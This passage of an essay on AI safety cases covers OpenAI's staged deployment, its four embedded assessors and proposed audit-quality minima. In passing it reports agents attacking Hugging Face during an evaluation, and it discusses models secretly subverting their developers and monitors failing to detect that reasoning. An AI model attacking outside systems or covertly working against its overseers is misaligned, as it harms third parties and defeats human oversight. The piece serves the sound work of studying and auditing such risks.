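Companies that train the most capable models have begun to write out the argument for each step. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making such a case before training a new frontier model. There is good reason to do this earlier than release, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

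OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next of three stages:

| Stage | What the model can reach |
|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet access |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, and the company's messages, code and systems |
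| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to |

Granting autonomy in stages like this has an unavoidable weakness, because the isolation that keeps a model from doing much harm in the research stage also prevents it from showing how it would behave with more access. OpenAI relies more on isolation in the first stage and more on the model's own good behaviour in later ones, so evidence of that behaviour matters most when the setting has just changed. At each stage, the company asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, and its reviewers have to judge what counts as sufficient.

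Outside assessors could test that judgement. On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; may publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
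| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's work shows what evidence a safety case needs. It will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. As with the March claim about emails, one example would disprove the first claim, but supporting it requires complete records. In this case, it also requires a reviewer able to recognise an attempt. If the reasoning would not be detectable, finding no attempts in the records is very weak evidence that none occurred.

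thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. This last gap is serious, because the 30-minute pause rule protects nobody if staff don't apply it. An assessor could check by listing the alerts and comparing the time of each with the time of the pause or the finding of a false alarm.

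Ghanem and Al-Bander come closest to a general standard for the quality of such evidence. They propose minimum grades for the auditor's organisation and technology as well as for the records:

| Risk | Auditor's organisation | Auditor's technology | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model | Logs controlled by the provider |
| High | A separate organisation paid by the audited company | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with checkpoints held outside |
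| Safety-critical | Appointed and paid by a third party, with enforceable access | Same as for high risk | Records from attested execution |

OpenAI's four assessors would not meet the safety-critical minimum, because OpenAI chose them and agreed the terms of their access.

Ghanem and Al-Bander call the minima placeholders. In their model, an internal team with independent technology and attested records fails the high-risk minimum but catches and reports at least 51.6% of faults of each kind. For three of the four kinds, an audit that exactly meets the minimum catches and reports at most 45.8%. These percentages rest on assumed values, but they show that strength in one column can make up for weakness in another, which fixed minima don't account for.

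The grades also don't depend on how many decisions the auditor has reviewed. An audit of 30 decisions could meet the safety-critical minimum, but even if none of the 30 showed a violation, the retailer's agent could still be committing nearly 1,000 violations a day.
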